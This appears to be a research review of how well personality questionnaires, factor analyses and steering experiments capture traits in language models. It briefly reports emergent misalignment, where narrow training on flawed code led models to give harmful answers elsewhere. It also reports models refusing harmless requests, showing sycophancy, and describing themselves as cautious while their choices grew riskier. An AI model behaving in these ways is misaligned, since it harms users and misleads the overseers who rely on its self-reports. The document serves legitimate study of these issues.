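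What remains after removing the bias may not be neuroticism either. In the equation, anything that moves the answers to ordinary and reverse-keyed items apart counts as part of the trait. Meyer and colleagues point out that this includes social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. A model trained to present itself as calm would get a low neuroticism score, however it behaves elsewhere.

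Bias also explains why some scales look reliable in models. After reverse-scoring, bias raises the covariance between two items keyed in the same direction and lowers it between two items keyed in opposite directions. If no items are reverse-scored, each covariance equals the trait variance plus the bias variance. In a long scale where half the items are reverse-scored, the effects of bias nearly cancel and the average covariance is close to the trait variance alone.

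Meyer and colleagues tested this prediction on 29 scales and tasks, including choices between lotteries. Instruments with a larger share of reverse-keyed items had a lower average correlation between items, and this relationship was stronger in models (r = −0.95) than in people (r = −0.41). In models, the average correlation between items was 0.61 on instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, and Cronbach's alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced instruments, where about half the items are reverse-keyed, the average correlation was near zero and alpha fell as low as −0.52. Changing the order of the options or keeping earlier answers in the prompt hardly affected the pattern. A high alpha across models is therefore weak evidence of a trait unless the instrument is balanced.

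### 244 models and 3% of the variance

Some Big Five items, such as those about parties, make little sense for a language model. Zierahn and colleagues checked five questionnaires for content validity, or whether the items suit the respondent and cover the trait. The original human items did not reach a sufficient level of content validity, but items adapted for language models could. They gave the best questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families.

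Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variance in scores, but averaging many answers could still distinguish the models. If the other 97% were independent noise, the average of 100 answers would have a reliability of 0.76 by the earlier formula. A study can therefore detect reliable differences that are too small to matter to a user.

This helps reconcile the result with that of Shao and colleagues, who found that their nine models differed on 19 of 20 dimensions from seven questionnaires. Each model's answers were consistent enough across repeated runs to identify it. But a stable response bias would also make a model identifiable, so this consistency is no evidence that the questionnaires measured the intended traits.

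Zierahn and colleagues also found that four of the five traits correlated with one another at 0.92 or higher. If four scores all correlate at 0.92, a single dimension accounts for (1 + 3 × 0.92) / 4, or 94%, of their variance. The four scores therefore give almost the same information about a model, even when a questionnaire reports them as separate traits.

Training may explain much of the merger. Zierahn and colleagues compared base models directly with their instruction-tuned versions and found that training shifted scores towards socially desirable traits. In a sample of models with different amounts of such training, those with more will tend to score higher on every desirable trait. The traits then correlate across the sample for the same reason that worry and depressed mood correlated more strongly when Fisher and colleagues combined patients with healthy people. To find out whether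 training explains all of it, researchers would have to check whether the traits still merge among models with similar training.

### Factors designed for models

Perhaps the Big Five are just the wrong dimensions. The 300 items that Contreras gave to 25 models concern things that chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Of these, 240 are statements to rate and 60 ask the model to choose what it would do in a scenario. The statements produced five factors:

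| Factor | What a high score indicates |
|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user, structures answers and engages with the request |
| Deference | Stays within the request and withholds judgement |
| Guardedness | Is cautious and refuses ambiguous requests |
| Boldness | Gives original, confident and opinionated answers |
| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, introductions and offers of further help |

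These factors did not reproduce the Big Five. The largest absolute correlation between a factor and a Big Five score was 0.53, and no correlation remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93 for each factor, but the boldness and verbosity scales kept few reverse-keyed items, so response bias could have raised their alphas.

Contreras compared the factors from the first 15 runs with those from the last 15. The loadings matched almost perfectly, with similarity coefficients of at least 0.957. But both halves came from the same 25 models. With so few models, about 5% of unrelated pairs of statements correlate beyond ±0.4 by chance. The 240 statements form 28,680 pairs, so we would expect more than 1,400 such correlations even if none of the statements were related. These would appear in both halves, because each model's average answers hardly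 change between halves. The comparison therefore shows that the factors describe these models consistently, but other models might have different factors.

Leaving out one developer at a time is a better test. At least 90% of the items Contreras had kept stayed on their original factor, whichever developer was left out. Verbosity was the most fragile factor, and the similarity of its loadings fell to 0.61 without OpenAI's four models. Contreras does not claim that the five factors are independent of the models in the study.

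To see whether the questionnaire scores predict behaviour, Contreras collected 2,500 replies to everyday requests. Three language models rated all of them, and 151 people rated 300 of them. Ratings by people and by models correlated at 0.51 on average across the five factors, but the questionnaire scores correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 scored far below the average model on guardedness, but people rated its replies as slightly more guarded than average.

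Noise in the human ratings explains only part of the gap. Their reliability was between 0.31 and 0.62, which limits even a perfect questionnaire's correlation with them to between 0.55 and 0.78. The correlation for verbosity came closest to its limit, at 0.40, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. Self-reported verbosity also correlated only weakly with the number of words a model wrote, at 0.12.

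The models' rankings on scenario items were unrelated to their rankings on statements about the same behaviour, with an average correlation of −0.07. The five factors therefore seem to describe how models rate statements about themselves, and only to a small extent how they answer users.

Zhao and colleagues analysed what 80 models did while working on tasks, rather than how the models described themselves. They began with 318 measures of actions and language and kept the 79 that were stable within a task, consistent across tasks and different enough between models. Factor analysis of the models' averages gave six factors, which they called planful, deliberate, talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist. A planful model states what it will do next at almost every step, while an energetic one remarks on its own checking, for example with "let me check".

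These factors were only weakly related to the models' answers to a Big Five questionnaire. The energetic factor, for example, correlated with self-reported extraversion at 0.07. The factors' names can also be misleading. A "responsible" model writes "we", "please" and "thanks", which is closer to politeness than to responsibility, and the "talkative" factor measures whether a model writes full sentences, regardless of how much it writes.

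Zhao and colleagues kept only behaviours that differ between models, much as Allport and Odbert had done for people in their dictionary search. A habit that every model shares therefore cannot appear in the factors, however important it is to users. Training can also create factors by changing several habits from one generation to the next. Newer models were more planful (the factor's correlation with release date was 0.42) and much less "responsible" (−0.68). Some of the factor structure may therefore reflect differences between old and new models, and it could look different among models released in the same month.

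### Individual patterns in word ratings

Models may also differ in ways that no trait scale captures. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, asked ten open models to rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how pleasant, exciting or moral each word is. They repeated every rating five times and collected about 74.9 million in total. Their equation splits each one into five parts:

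rating = overall average + consensus about the word + bias of the model + idiosyncrasy of the model for that word + noise

Suppose model A rates "storm" 6 and "wedding" 8 for excitement, while model B rates them 8 and 6. Both models average 7, so neither is biased relative to the other. Both words also average 7, so they don't differ in consensus. The models still disagree about each word, and this disagreement goes into the equation's idiosyncrasy term.

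Idiosyncrasy accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, far more than expected by chance. It ranged from 4.8% for how pleasant words are to 34.0% for how strongly they suggest one gender. Consensus accounted for 32.1% on average. (Kriegmair and Wulff call this part "trait", although it belongs to the words and has nothing to do with personality.)

The equation removes a model's constant lean towards one end of the scale, but other response styles can look like idiosyncrasy. A model that uses extreme numbers more than the others will rate exciting words higher and dull words lower than they do. A second analysis suggests that this habit doesn't fully explain the idiosyncrasies. The researchers predicted each model's idiosyncrasies on one scale from idiosyncrasies on the other 13. A model's own idiosyncrasies explained between 1.74 and 3.43 times as much variance as those of other models.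 If the models differed only in how widely they spread their ratings, their deviations would follow the same pattern across words, and another model's idiosyncrasies should have predicted them about as well.

This is better evidence of individuality than a questionnaire profile. It is also evidence about organisation within a model, because the deviations on different scales are correlated across words. But the deviations are measured from the consensus of ten models, so adding other models would change them. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the deviations predict what a model does in a conversation.

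People can recognise a model's writing style without knowing its personality, just as they can with a human writer. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a program to identify which of five chatbots had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. Accuracy fell to 59.8%, compared with 25% by guessing, for four instruction-tuned models of different sizes from one family, Qwen2.5. Shuffling the words hardly reduced accuracy, so much of the difference between models lies in their choice of words.

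### What the population contains

Researchers choose their samples in different ways because there is no agreed population of models to draw from. Meyer and colleagues tried to include nearly all suitable open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Kriegmair and Wulff favoured recent releases over established families. Zhao and colleagues could use only models with enough public records on at least two kinds of task. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) says that its models do not represent the wider population. It reports how many of them agree and how each one changes between conditions, and neither result requires a population estimate.

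Even if a study included every published model, it would have to decide how much each one counts. *PhyloLM* (2024) reports that developers add a few hundred language models to Hugging Face each day, and *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) lists 143 models in the family of Qwen2.5-7B alone. If every model counts equally, such relatives make up much of the population. If models are weighted by their number of users, a few commercial products make up most of it. Two behaviours may correlate under one weighting and not the other. The choice of weighting depends on the purpose of the comparison.

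Models from different companies are also related. Sun and colleagues note that the models' training data overlap considerably, often including the same web pages and Wikipedia articles. Some developers also train one model on the outputs of another, a practice called distillation. Sun and colleagues found that a model trained this way can inherit many of the other model's quirks. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* adds that developers use broadly similar methods in the later stages of training.

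Some relationships between models are discovered only through tests. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compares the weights of two models to determine whether developers trained them independently. It confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was not independent of Meta's Llama 2 70B.

Outputs can also reveal unexpected similarities between models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although neither company had publicly stated a direct connection between them. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers. If this trend continues, better models will be less useful as separate respondents.

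### How many independent respondents there are

Two traits can correlate across models simply because many of the models share a base model. In an invented example, one base model apologises often and writes many bulleted lists, another does neither, and twenty developers make small changes to each. Across the resulting 40 models, apologies and lists correlate almost perfectly. But there are only two independent observations, because each model inherited either both habits or neither from its base model. Any two features that distinguish the base models would correlate in the same way.

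For a rough idea of how much information related models provide, we can extend the formula used earlier for repeated biographies:

effective number of models = number of models / (1 + (typical family size − 1) × share of variance between families)

The typical family size is the size of each model's family, averaged over all models. Contreras's study included four models from OpenAI, three each from Anthropic and Google, two from DeepSeek and one each from thirteen other developers. The typical family size is therefore (4 × 4 + 3 × 3 + 3 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 13) / 25, or 2.04. If developers account for 80% of the variance in an item, the 25 models provide about as much information about its average as 14 independent models would. If developers account for half the variance, the equivalent is about 16 independent models.

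Zierahn and colleagues' 244 models come from 49 families, or about five models per family. If 80% of the variance lies between families, the 244 models would be equivalent to at most 58 independent models, and fewer if some families are much larger than others. The loss is smaller for a correlation between two items, because the formula then uses the product of the shares of the two items' variance that lie between families. If both shares are 80%, the product is 64%, and the equivalent number of independent models rises to 15 for Contreras and 69 for Zierahn and colleagues.

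Even these numbers are too high, because the formula assumes that models from different families are independent. Shared data and distillation across companies violate this assumption, and nobody knows by how much.

Researchers can at least check how much a result depends on any one model family. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, gave 13 cognitive tasks to 54 open models and compared them with people. In one memory task, the models had to say whether a letter matched the one two places earlier. They wrongly reported a match for ordinary letters about 26 percentage points more often than people did. This difference stayed between 23 and 27 points whichever family the researchers left out. To estimate the uncertainty, they resampled whole families instead of single models. They counted 23 families after merging versions of the same series, compared with 28 under the original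 labels, so the number of families depends on how researchers group the models.

Linguists have the same difficulty when they compare languages that share an ancestor. *Computational Typology* (2025) explains that giving each language family its own average corrects only part of the problem, because some members of a family are more closely related than others. Linguists therefore also include family trees in their statistical models. *PhyloLM* reconstructs such trees for language models by comparing the text they generate, and recovers known families. These trees are approximations, because developers sometimes average the weights of several models, giving the new model more than one parent.

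### From the population back to one model

Even if researchers solved all these problems and found a clean set of factors in a large sample of independent models, using balanced items that predict behaviour, the factors would describe how models differ from one another. Molenaar's objection would still apply, with models in place of people. In an invented example, three models answer two kinds of question. Caution is rated from 1 to 7, and length is the number of words in the answer.

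| Model | Ordinary question: caution | Ordinary question: length | Sensitive question: caution | Sensitive question: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 200 | 3 | 100 |
| B | 3 | 300 | 5 | 200 |
| C | 5 | 400 | 7 | 300 |

The three models have average caution scores of 2, 4 and 6 and average answer lengths of 150, 250 and 350 words. Caution and length correlate at +1 across models, perhaps because more cautious models add more disclaimers. Within each model the correlation is −1, because the model answers sensitive questions with short refusals. A researcher who averaged each model's answers would find a factor on which caution and length load in the same direction, but that factor would not describe how answers vary within any model in the table.

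As with people, the covariance of averages across models is separate from the covariance within each model. Meyer and colleagues collected one answer per item from each model, so their data can't be used to estimate covariance within a model. Zhao and colleagues removed the within-model covariance by averaging over each model's records before the factor analysis. Contreras kept the prompt for each item the same across repeated runs, so the differences between runs mainly reflect random sampling.

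Some properties that differ between models cannot vary within a single model. In Hou and colleagues' study, the models' scores on the 13 tasks varied along two dimensions, and the first was closely related to model size. A model with fixed weights always has the same size, so Borsboom and colleagues would call this dimension locally irrelevant. It may still affect what the model does, just as poor eyesight can affect what a person does even if it never changes.

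The between-model structure would be a better guide to a single model if all models had the same within-model structure. The evidence so far suggests that models agree only partly. Kocielnik and colleagues, for example, found strongly positive correlations between stated intentions and behaviour in one Claude model and negative ones in another. Hunter and colleagues strengthened one tendency at a time in three models and measured the effect on others. When they did this by training on example answers, the patterns of change correlated at about 0.69 between models. That is considerable agreement, but two of the three were the base and instruction-tuned versions of the same Qwen model.

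The internal activity of models shows a similar mixture. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) analysed how three models from different companies represent about 240 traits. The main dimension, which runs roughly from conscientious to impulsive, was similar in all three, with correlations above 0.81. But it took four dimensions to account for 70% of the variance in Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B, and seven in Llama 3.3 70B. Like the directions that Geng and colleagues found, these representations are only indirect evidence about a model's own tendencies.

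A reliable factor across models can still help a buyer choose between them. In Zhao and colleagues' data, planfulness correlated with task success at 0.38, so a buyer who knows nothing else about two models would do better on average by choosing the more planful one, whatever the cause of the correlation.

The correlation between planfulness and success across 80 models does not show whether more planning would improve a particular model. Newer models tend to be more planful, and they may succeed more often because of other improvements. Making an existing model state a plan at every step could help it, have no effect or waste time on simple tasks. A developer can find out which only by changing how much that model plans and measuring what else changes.

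## Testing trait structure by intervening on one model

An experiment on a single model needs no reference population. A researcher can change a suspected cause inside the model and compare the model's behaviour before and after. The researcher can also undo the change exactly and repeat the experiment as often as needed.

### What a single cause predicts

If extraversion is a single cause inside a model, the measurement equation predicts the effect of changing it:

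change in behaviour *j* = (loading of behaviour *j*) × change in the level of the trait

If three extraverted behaviours have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, raising the model's extraversion by 2 should change them by 1.6, 1.4 and 1.2. A weaker intervention, or a different way of raising extraversion, should change them in the same proportions. Behaviours that depend on other traits should stay the same, unless extraversion affects those traits too. Extraverted behaviours that the researcher did not target should also change, such as how often the model makes small talk while helping with a spreadsheet.

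It is hard to tell whether an intervention changes the trait itself. Training a model to ask more questions may change only that habit, so even if the model gets no livelier, extraversion could still cause both question-asking and liveliness. The opposite error is a bigger risk in the experiments below. An intervention may change several habits separately, and because they change together, they seem to have a common cause.

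### Shaping a model with adjectives

Besides validating questionnaires with personas, Serapio-García and colleagues tried to set a model's traits to chosen levels. They adapted Goldberg's lists of adjectives, such as "silent" and "talkative" for extraversion. A psychometrician added more, and the final 104 adjectives covered all 30 facets, the narrower traits into which the 300-item test divides the Big Five. Qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely" produced nine levels of each of the five traits. The researchers combined these 45 levels with the 50 biographies to make 2,250 prompts, and the models answered all 300 items under each one.

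The scores followed the instructions closely in eleven of the twelve models tested, with an average rank correlation of at least 0.80 between the requested level and the score. The largest possible change in a median score from the lowest level to the highest was 4 points. The average change was 3.67 points in Flan-PaLM 540B but only 0.78 in Mistral 7B Instruct.

Scores for traits that the prompt did not mention changed much less. In one 62-billion-parameter version of Flan-PaLM, the median openness score stayed near 3 whichever other trait the researchers targeted, and extraversion and agreeableness were similarly stable. Conscientiousness and neuroticism scores changed more than the other three when the prompt targeted a different trait, but still less than when it targeted them.

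Prompts controlled scores less well when they set all five traits at once, each to extremely high or extremely low. Flan-PaLM 8B's agreeableness score moved from 2.37 to 4.12 when the prompt set agreeableness alone, but only from 2.88 to 3.52 when it set all five traits. In Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, scores still moved by at least 2.5 points on average. The 8B model may have had trouble following a long list of adjectives, so this is weak evidence that its traits interfere with one another.

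The researchers also had four models write social media posts under the same 2,250 prompts, and a program trained on human text estimated personality from each set of posts. These estimates correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. The comparison favours the models because the prompts included many extreme characters, and a wider spread of trait levels raises a correlation.

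### A prompt that names the trait

These experiments show that large models can follow a detailed description of a character, but they are a poor test of whether a trait is a single cause. The prompt for low extraversion contains adjectives for every facet of extraversion. A model told that it is extremely silent and extremely unenergetic can answer questions about talking and energy separately, and both scores will fall. A prompt could also make a model talkative, tidy and fond of jazz. Its answers on all three subjects would change together, but that would not show that a single trait causes them.

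The same objection applies to the social media posts. The adjectives were in the prompt for both the questionnaire and the posts, so the adjectives alone could produce the correlation of 0.67, without any lasting disposition in the model. A stricter experiment would mention only talkativeness and check whether the model also becomes more energetic. Even if it did, that might reflect what the model has learned about how trait words go together.

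Kocielnik and colleagues found that models' Big Five scores were almost unrelated to their behaviour. Answers to questions based on the theory of planned behaviour were more closely related to behaviour. This psychological theory predicts an action from a person's intentions and attitudes towards that specific action, so one question asked about flipping cards carefully in a particular card game. The study also tested whether personas change behaviour as well as self-descriptions. The experiment used 30 characters. Each model answered the questions in one conversation and did the task in another, with the same character description in both.

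The characters made self-descriptions more consistent between conversations in three quarters of the combinations of model and task, but behaviour mostly did not follow these descriptions. Across characters, stated intentions correlated with sycophantic behaviour at only 0.09. The correlation for honesty was 0.38, lower than the 0.53 the researchers found when they varied the settings without characters. Averaged over the tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B showed a clear positive relationship, and both had shown a stronger one without characters.

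A reliable relationship can also be the opposite of the one expected. In a test of implicit bias, stronger intentions to sort words without bias went with more stereotyped answers, both within one conversation (−0.59) and between separate ones (−0.66). Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that self-description and behaviour both come from training in this case. But a model's training is the same under all its settings, so training can produce this correlation only by determining how self-description and behaviour change with the settings.

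### Adding a trait to the model's internal activity

Researchers can also intervene without telling the model anything. As a model processes text, each layer passes on a list of several thousand numbers for every token. Geng and colleagues found directions in these numbers that correspond to traits, but they did not establish whether the directions influence what the model writes. Activation steering tests this by adding a direction while the model is running:

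steered activity = original activity + strength × trait direction

The best-known version is persona vectors, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a plain-language description of a trait. The method finds the trait's direction by subtracting averages, as Geng and colleagues did. Applying the direction with negative strength suppresses the trait, and developers can also use it to monitor whether a model is drifting towards the trait. The original traits included sycophancy and "evil", which are not Big Five traits.

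Big Five studies seem to disagree about how much steering affects a model's open-ended answers. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* found that steering along an extraversion direction changed which statements Llama 3.3 70B chose to describe itself. This effect disappeared when the prompt also contained a character description, and steering had little visible influence on open-ended answers. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (Blas, Jia and Ferrara, 2026) found strong effects on open-ended answers, and its best steering method outperformed an established prompting method in 11 of 14 models.

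The amount of steering may explain much of this difference. The first study added the direction only at the last token of the prompt, while Blas and colleagues added it throughout the answer and found that steering more tokens had a stronger effect. They also searched a much wider range of strengths, stopping when the answers were no longer fluent.

However, strong steering can make a model behave abnormally. Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026), in *FATE-5*, had pairs of steered models talk to each other for ten turns. Human raters correctly identified which of the two was meant to have more of a trait 78.5% of the time, but rated the conversations only 20.2 out of 100 for naturalness. Conversations between models given their trait scores in a prompt were rated 74.4. Behaviours that change together in a model steered this strongly may not change together in ordinary use.

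### Which traits move together

Steering one Big Five trait usually moves others. Blas and colleagues increased the steering strength in ten steps and scored all five traits at each step. Targeted traits changed in a roughly straight line in 96% of cases, and untargeted traits did so in 56%. They also report a "leakage" figure, for example 0.4 for Qwen3-8B and 0.7 for Gemma 3 12B. They describe it as how much the other traits move per unit of change in the target, but their formula averages correlations, so it measures how steadily the other traits move, not how far. A trait that drifts by a hundredth of a point at every step would count as much as one that moves by a whole point.

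*PERSONA* (2026) reports that steering a model towards "nervous" raised its nervousness score by 83.8 points and its carelessness score by 15.4, or 18% as much. The directions for the two traits correlated at 0.60, so for this pair the overlap was a poor guide to the size of the effect on carelessness. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) also found overlapping directions, such as those for agreeableness and openness. When the researchers removed the overlap, steering became much less effective.

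People's Big Five traits correlate weakly, so a change in one trait would normally come with some change in others. In the Big Two, one model of these correlations, conscientiousness, agreeableness and low neuroticism go together, as do extraversion and openness. Blas and colleagues checked four pairs of traits in 13 language models. They counted a pair as a match only if steering either trait, up or down, moved the other in the expected direction.

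The relationship between agreeableness and conscientiousness matched the human pattern in ten models, agreeableness and neuroticism in nine, extraversion and openness in four, and neuroticism and conscientiousness in one. No model matched on all four pairs, and Blas and colleagues conclude that the pattern departs from the human one. Still, 24 of the 52 comparisons matched. If each match required four coin flips to come out right, we would expect about three by chance. The models partly resemble the human pattern, to a degree that varies from model to model.

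Even this resemblance may come partly from the scoring. Blas and colleagues apparently scored these answers with classifiers trained on the same statements they had used to derive the directions. If the statements for agreeableness and conscientiousness use similar language, an answer that becomes more agreeable will also score higher on conscientiousness.

The groupings researchers find in a model depend partly on which behaviours they choose to study, just as the groupings found in people depended partly on the lists of trait words used. Hunter, Terry and colleagues found three clusters of tendencies. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) looked for five independent directions for behavioural tendencies, including how a model handles risk, but found one dominant dimension, agency, with smaller effects specific to each tendency. It also found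 that a direction can accurately predict a tendency from the model's activity without changing the behaviour when added to that activity. Nobody has recovered five separate human-like traits this way.

### Saying and doing

Most of these experiments measured answers to questionnaires or to questions about what the model would do. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) also measured the choices that four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters made in two gambling games used in psychology. In one game, the player turns over cards for points until deciding to stop, and in the other, the player pumps up a balloon that may burst. The models also answered a Big Five questionnaire and one about risky activities.

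The researchers obtained directions from four sources: descriptions of risk-taking people, a Big Five profile associated with risk-taking, instructions to take risks in a particular game, and the model's own choices. They obtained the last by comparing the model's activity in situations where it tended to turn over many cards with its activity where it tended to turn over few. They also added random directions of the same size. The table gives the median effect of each kind of direction, in standard deviations of the random directions' effects. The researchers counted effects above 3.5 as real.

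| Source of the direction | Effect on self-description | Effect on choices in the games |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-taking people | 6.6 | 0.7 |
| Big Five profile | 8.9 | 0.4 |
| Instructions for a game | 33.4 (risk questionnaire), 6.9 (Big Five) | 6.2 |
| The model's own choices | 1.8 | 42.1 |

Kocielnik and colleagues intervened on models using directions in their internal activations. Directions derived from trait descriptions, including one built with the persona vector method, changed what the models wrote about themselves in 31 of 40 tests but changed their choices in none of 40. Directions derived from a model's own choices changed its choices but not what it wrote about itself. Only directions derived from the game instructions changed both. Most of their effect on choices came from simple cues, such as a preference for larger numbers, and 32% of the effect remained after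 the researchers removed such cues from the directions.

Adding a direction for riskier choices together with one for more cautious self-description, or the reverse pair, moved choices and self-description in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. A questionnaire could therefore indicate that a model has become more cautious when its choices have become riskier.

The result contradicts the prediction that changing a trait should change both self-description and behaviour, at least for risk-taking in these models. Broad traits predict specific behaviours only weakly even in people, which could explain a weak effect of the Big Five profile on two games, but not why descriptions specifically about risk-taking did no better. A direction derived from a model's own choices in one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other, so even choices in the two games showed little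 sign of a common cause.

A direction that fails to change behaviour is not the cause of that behaviour, but the model might still have a general tendency to take risks that none of the nine methods found. The models were also small, and the games involved single decisions rather than long tasks.

### Training on narrow data

Training changes a model's weights and so produces a new model, but comparing it with the original still counts as intervening on one system. The training examples need not mention a trait. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with hidden security flaws, and the models began to give harmful answers on subjects unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* cites this as evidence that narrow training can shift a model's behaviour much more widely.

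This fits the prediction of a common cause better than the experiments with adjectives do, because the researchers trained one behaviour and others followed. The behaviours share harmfulness, which overlaps with low agreeableness but is not one of the Big Five. The common cause might also be a persona, if training on such code makes the model write as a character who would produce it.

Narrow training can also connect behaviour with self-description. Kocielnik and colleagues' study of risk-taking cites other work by Betley's group in which models trained on risky choices came to describe themselves as risk-seeking. Steering with a model's own choices had hardly any effect on its self-description. The two methods may act on different parts of a model, or training may strengthen a weak connection between behaviour and self-description.

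In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) trained eleven versions of Llama-3-8B on different kinds of text, such as legal, biomedical or literary writing, using about 69 million tokens for each. They then gave every version a Big Five test. They report that the versions had distinct trait profiles and that text with more commands produced higher extraversion. They also found that lower scores on social traits were associated with better performance on complex reasoning.

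The researchers call the connection between the text and the traits causal, which is too strong. The training did cause whatever changed in each version, but legal and literary texts differ in far more than how many commands they contain. With eleven versions, two unrelated measurements will correlate beyond ±0.6 about one time in twenty. The researchers also continued training a base model without instruction tuning, and Serapio-García and colleagues had found that base models answer Big Five items too inconsistently for reliable scores, so the differences between the profiles may not be differences in personality.

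### Whether the directions import the human category

Steering a model is circular in the same way as prompting it if the steering direction comes from prompts that name a trait. The researcher chooses a category, collects examples of it and finds a direction that separates them from their opposites. If steering along that direction makes the model produce more of the same kind of text, this shows that the model can represent the category, but not that the category organises its behaviour when nobody has asked for the trait.

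In *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered three models along eight "functions", such as introverted thinking, from a theory that Carl Jung developed without factor analysis. To find the steering direction for each function, they subtracted the model's average activity for the ten lowest-scoring fictional characters from its average for the ten highest-scoring. All eight scores moved in all three models, by between about 10 and 53 points on a 100-point scale. The smaller changes may be partly due to chance, because the researchers searched for the layer and strength that gave the widest range. If researchers can steer a model along both Jung's functions and the Big Five, successful steering cannot show which of them describes the model's own organisation.

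The same problem affects attempts to measure personality directly from internal activity. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, prompt a model to express a trait and then to avoid it, and another model scores both sets of answers. They then find where the model's activity under a neutral prompt lies between the two:

trait score = low score + position × (high score − low score)

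If the low and high scores are 10 and 90 and the neutral activity lies 60% of the way from low to high, the trait score is 10 + 0.6 × 80 = 58. Ma and colleagues report that these scores are more stable than questionnaire scores when the wording changes. But the formula would also give a stable score for how much the model resembles a pirate, so researchers need other evidence that the dimension is worth measuring.

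Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, relied less on trait words. For each trait, they wrote 500 pairs of opposite reactions to the same situation. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activity into thousands of separate features, to find features that were active for one reaction and not the other. The conscientiousness feature was active for 347 of the conscientious reactions and 31 of their opposites. After they reworded all the reactions, the numbers were 349 and 20, so the feature does not depend on particular words.

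Zhang and colleagues based the reactions on the facets of a Big Five questionnaire, so the test still relied on a human category. A feature may also cover only part of a trait. The agreeableness feature was active for 202 of the 500 agreeable reactions. Each of the six facets supplied about 83 pairs, so a feature that responded to only two or three facets, such as those about sympathy, could be active that often.

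Effects on behaviour outside the original category are better evidence, because the researcher did not build them into the direction. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), which steers similar features, found that increasing agreeableness made the model better at social tasks such as managing anger but slightly worse at tasks that require self-assertion. Increasing openness helped with creativity and adaptability but made the model worse at managing responsibilities. Psychologists have found similar trade-offs in people. The steering results suggest that the features affect more than self-description, although the model may also have learned from human text how an agreeable character handles an argument.

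Some steering experiments are therefore still informative despite the objection. A researcher can choose a direction using a human category and still discover that the category fails, as happened with risk-taking. Success is harder to interpret without a comparison. A researcher could derive a direction from three facets of extraversion and measure its effect on behaviours that belong to the other three, then repeat the procedure with an invented trait made up of six unrelated facets. If the remaining extraversion behaviours moved much more than those of the invented trait, this would suggest that the extraversion facets are related within the model and don't just share a human label.
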